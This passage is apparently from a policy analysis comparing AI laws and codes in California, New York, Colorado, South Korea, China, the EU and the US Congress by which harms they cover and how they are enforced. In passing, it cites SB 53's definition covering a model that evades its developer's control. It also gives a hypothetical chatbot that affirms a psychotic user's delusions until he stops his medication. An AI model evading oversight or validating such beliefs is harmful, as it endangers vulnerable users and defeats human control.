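CAICT offers better support for the idea that some harms are hard to write precise rules for. It says indicators for bias and invented answers are hard to standardise and quantify, partly because results depend on the setting and are difficult to reproduce. Yet in the same report, CAICT found invented answers in more than 10% of language models' outputs, and in more than 30% for models that also handle images or sound. Measurement is evidently possible, but developers lack an agreed method and limit, as they do for manipulation.

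The EU Code's second draft was both broad and precise in requiring risk tiers for discrimination, but no company ever had to apply it, so nobody knows whether the tiers would have worked. A simpler rule could combine Canada's duty to test for biased output with Seoul's requirement for a threshold that others can check. For example, the developer of a model used in recruitment would have to publish the largest difference in average ranking it would accept between equally qualified groups.

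## How binding laws draw the line

A legislature could make a rule like that binding, but laws do not necessarily cover more harms than voluntary codes. Under the G7 code, developers should consider weapons, bias and privacy, but nobody can fine a company that ignores it. California's law on advanced AI models carries penalties, yet a developer can comply without testing for bias. Binding rules in South Korea and China cover many more harms. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems but replaced it before it took effect.

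### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law deals only with "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI legislation, contains the definition. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

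- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These resemble three of the EU Code's four specified risks but are narrower, and the fourth, manipulation, is missing. The Code covers models that help people carry out large cyberattacks, while SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises the model. An attack on a hospital network in which a gang directed the model through every step would therefore fall outside SB 53's definition, however much damage it did.

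A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing its thresholds for catastrophic risk and its safeguards. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no thresholds of its own and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a developer could adopt lax thresholds, follow them and still comply.

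New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 concerned "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through CBRN weapons or a model's autonomous conduct. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley, explains that the original also required an annual independent audit and prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

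Hochul had signed the law on condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It removes the audit and the ban on release, and cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

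### South Korea, China and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, regulates AI systems by both their size and their use. Developers of the largest systems, which the government defines partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The Act does not limit this duty to named hazards. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results.

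South Korea's law covers more kinds of harm than California's, but its sanctions are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's, and a company that neglects its risk duties first receives an order to correct the problem. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines, so companies faced little risk of one during 2026.

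China's interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services that companies offer to the public. They require providers to prevent discrimination based on traits such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health when choosing training data and when running the service. Providers must also respect privacy and not endanger people's physical or mental health. The article that sets out these duties also forbids content that undermines state power or national unity.

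A Chinese national standard in effect since November 2025 turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 kinds of unsafe content in five groups, one of which is discrimination. A provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Most public chatbots must also register with the authorities, who can keep a service off the market if it does badly. China therefore has a compulsory test for discrimination with a numerical pass mark, which the EU Code lacks.

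Colorado tried to prevent discrimination more directly. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that xAI sued to block the law and that a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

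The new law applies from 1 January 2027. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, it removes the duty of care and the requirement for companies that use such systems to run risk management programmes. The remaining rules mostly give people information. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool and, if the tool contributes to a rejection, explain its role within 30 days. Applicants can ask which company made the tool, correct wrong data, and request a human review where this is "commercially reasonable".

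The company that builds the tool must tell employers about its known risks and limitations. A model provider has the same duty if it markets its model as a component for such tools, but not if a recruitment firm builds the model into a tool without the provider's knowledge. Neither has to test for bias, so a provider that never looks for it has nothing to disclose, as under the EU Code.

### The three bills in Congress

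The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026, but members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, taking it from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan released a revised version in November, which adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own.

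The other two proposals are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

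The bills differ more in how strictly they would control the most advanced models than in which harms they address. A biased recruitment tool would hardly justify blocking a model under any of them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might still cover such a tool, since a job applicant is a third party, but only if a low ranking counts as an "action" by the model.

### Three harms under each regime

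Three cases illustrate these differences. In the first, someone without laboratory experience uses a model's guidance to get past the steps at which amateurs trying to make a biological weapon usually fail. In the second, 5,000 employers use recruitment tools built on a biased model. In the third, a man with a history of psychosis talks to a chatbot every night. Its replies support his belief that his neighbours are poisoning him, and he stops taking his medication.

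The table shows who must act under each regime, and whether they must do so before or after harm occurs. It leaves out general laws, such as those on equality or product liability.

| Regime | Help with a biological weapon | Biased hiring | Chatbot worsens one user's illness | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's model rules and the Code | Model provider, before release | Model provider, before release, if it judges the risk systemic | Same as for hiring; report after serious harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
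| California, SB 53 | Developer, before release | Nobody | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer, before release | Nobody | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Nobody | Employer and toolmaker, by informing people before and after a decision | Nobody | $20,000 per violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developer of the largest systems, before and after release | Company offering the tool, before and during use | Developer of the largest systems, if it identifies the risk | Order to correct, then about $20,000 |
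| China, generative AI measures | Service provider, before launch, by testing for forbidden answers | Provider of a public service; an employer's internal tool may be exempt | Service provider, before and after launch | Refusal of registration, suspension, fines under other laws |
| Three US federal bills (not law) | Developer, before release | No clear duty | No clear duty | Government can block the model |

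All the regimes except Colorado's require someone to act before a model helps with a weapon, but the requirements are not equally effective. The Chinese tests check whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers. This catches direct requests for a recipe, but it is a poor measure of how much a model could help a novice who asks many harmless-looking questions. SB 53 addresses this problem better because it requires developers to assess capabilities. It excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", so a model that only repeats a textbook would not count.

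Colorado's law may do more about biased hiring than its weak duties suggest. Rejected applicants can find out the name and version of the tool, so 50 people turned down by 50 employers could discover that the same software had ranked them all. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. An employer that failed to send explanations to 1,000 applicants could owe $20 million if each failure counted as a separate violation. But the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can still be corrected.

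The man with psychosis has the least protection. SB 53 does not apply because he is one person, and Colorado's law does not apply because the chatbot made no decision about a job or a loan. California's companion chatbot law might not help him, because he might never mention suicide. Of the laws in the table, only China's clearly requires the provider to protect his mental health. Draft Chinese rules of December 2025 went further, requiring a person to take over a conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide.

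### Clear duties and limited staff

Supporters of narrow laws argue that companies can follow a rule only if they know what it covers. A developer can ask whether its model would help someone build a weapon, but it cannot foresee every harm that millions of users might suffer. According to CFO Dive, xAI made a similar complaint in its lawsuit over Colorado's first law, alleging that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The new law drops the term but confirms that developers and employers can be liable under the state's existing rules against discrimination.

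New York's experience suggests that a law can name few harms and still be unclear. The original RAISE Act dealt only with critical harm, yet Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer barred from creating an "unreasonable" risk has to guess which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

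Rules on discrimination can also be precise. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year and to publish how often the tools favour candidates of each sex and ethnic group. The city sets no limit on the differences between groups, but employers know exactly what to measure.

The argument from enforcement is stronger. Colorado's new law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement it in the 2026–27 budget year, half of which falls before the law takes effect, and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. One part-time employee could not check even a small fraction of the state's employers. California's attorney general has only a few large developers to watch and can quickly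 see whether they have published the required documents.

Checking documents is easier partly because it requires less of companies. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. SB 53 is enforceable, but its fines alone would not deter a developer that expected to earn far more from an early release.

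### Leaving room for other laws

A narrow law can also leave legislators free to deal with other harms separately. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and bills on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophe. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, mentions state bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. The duties in SB 53 add to those a developer has under other laws.

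This works only if the narrow law does not block others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically on the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state law. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. If one did, there might be no law covering the harms that Congress had left out.

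Even without such a clause, the other laws may be late or weak. Europe has postponed its high-risk rules on recruitment tools until December 2027, and Colorado abandoned its duty of care. A narrow scope did not protect New York's law, which lost its audit requirement and its ban on dangerous releases in the same spring. Legislators in both states removed the duties that would have required the most work from companies, whether those duties concerned bias or weapons.

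### What broader rules add

Broad rules protect people whose situations lawmakers didn't think to address. The man with psychosis is not covered by any of three American laws, though each is reasonable on its own terms. A general duty to protect users' health would cover him without a new law for each kind of illness or chatbot. Broad rules also cover harms that already occur, so regulators can compare complaints about a recruitment tool, for example, with its test results.

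A fixed list can also become outdated. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. In a press release published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He was recommending independent verifiers, but the problem he describes also applies to lists. South Korea's duty for the largest systems avoids this problem by not naming hazards, but it leaves developers to decide what to look for.

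A drawback of broad rules is that they can include political censorship, as China's do. The Chinese standard that tests chatbots for discrimination also tests whether they respect the government's political line, and providers have to satisfy both parts. South Korea's law is broad without including political censorship. Still, a law that defines harm more vaguely gives more power to whoever enforces it.

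A long list does not guarantee good tests either. The experiments by Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a model can answer questions about ethnic equality perfectly and still rank applicants by dialect. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examined more than 40 laws, standards and other documents from the EU, the United States and Asia, and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little guidance on how to carry them out.

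The EU's broad law and narrow code together still leave some gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, found that the AI Act covers malicious misuse relatively lightly, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. That is a sensible division of labour. But the study also found that the Act does not adequately address whether agents make fair decisions, which is the kind of harm the Code's drafters expected other rules to handle.

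### Whether codes shape later laws

Critics of narrow codes also worry that legislators will copy the short list of risks. There is good evidence that voluntary practice shaped the form of American law. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act begin with findings that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The laws then require such frameworks and penalise developers for breaking them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

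The evidence that legislators copied a code's list of harms is weaker. SB 53's list overlaps with the EU Code's, but it leaves out manipulation, which a legislator copying the Code would probably have included. The dates also make copying less likely. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code appeared. In 2024, two months before the Code's first draft came out, California's governor vetoed a bill that already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models.

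SB 53 also drew on a report that California's governor commissioned from a group of experts after the veto. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the law as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, so the figure of 50 was introduced while the bill was before the legislature. The overlap most likely arose because legislators, the EU's drafters and the companies drew on the same research about extreme risks.

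The clearest case of copying is New York's law, which took its definition from California's SB 53. OpenAI's framework for the EU Code also uses essentially the same figures for severe harm as SB 53. California's threshold could therefore affect what a company assesses in Europe, where the law sets no such minimum.

Voluntary codes can also broaden later laws, as the G7's list did with Recital 110 of the AI Act. The length of the list legislators adopt seems to depend on which text they are working from when they write the law.

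It is harder to show that codes delay legislation, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them. A company can argue that its voluntary framework makes a law unnecessary, but California's legislature found that the voluntary reports were not consistent enough to protect the public. Colorado's retreat followed a lawsuit and concerns about innovation, and had no obvious connection to any code.

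A weak law may be a greater obstacle to stronger regulation than a weak code, since legislators who have just passed a law can say they have dealt with the problem. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) warned that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation for this reason. California offers some evidence against this argument. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, the state had new proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, which would make its rules on advanced models stricter. The EU's ban on nudification apps shows that legislators can also add a harm that an earlier code left off its compulsory list.
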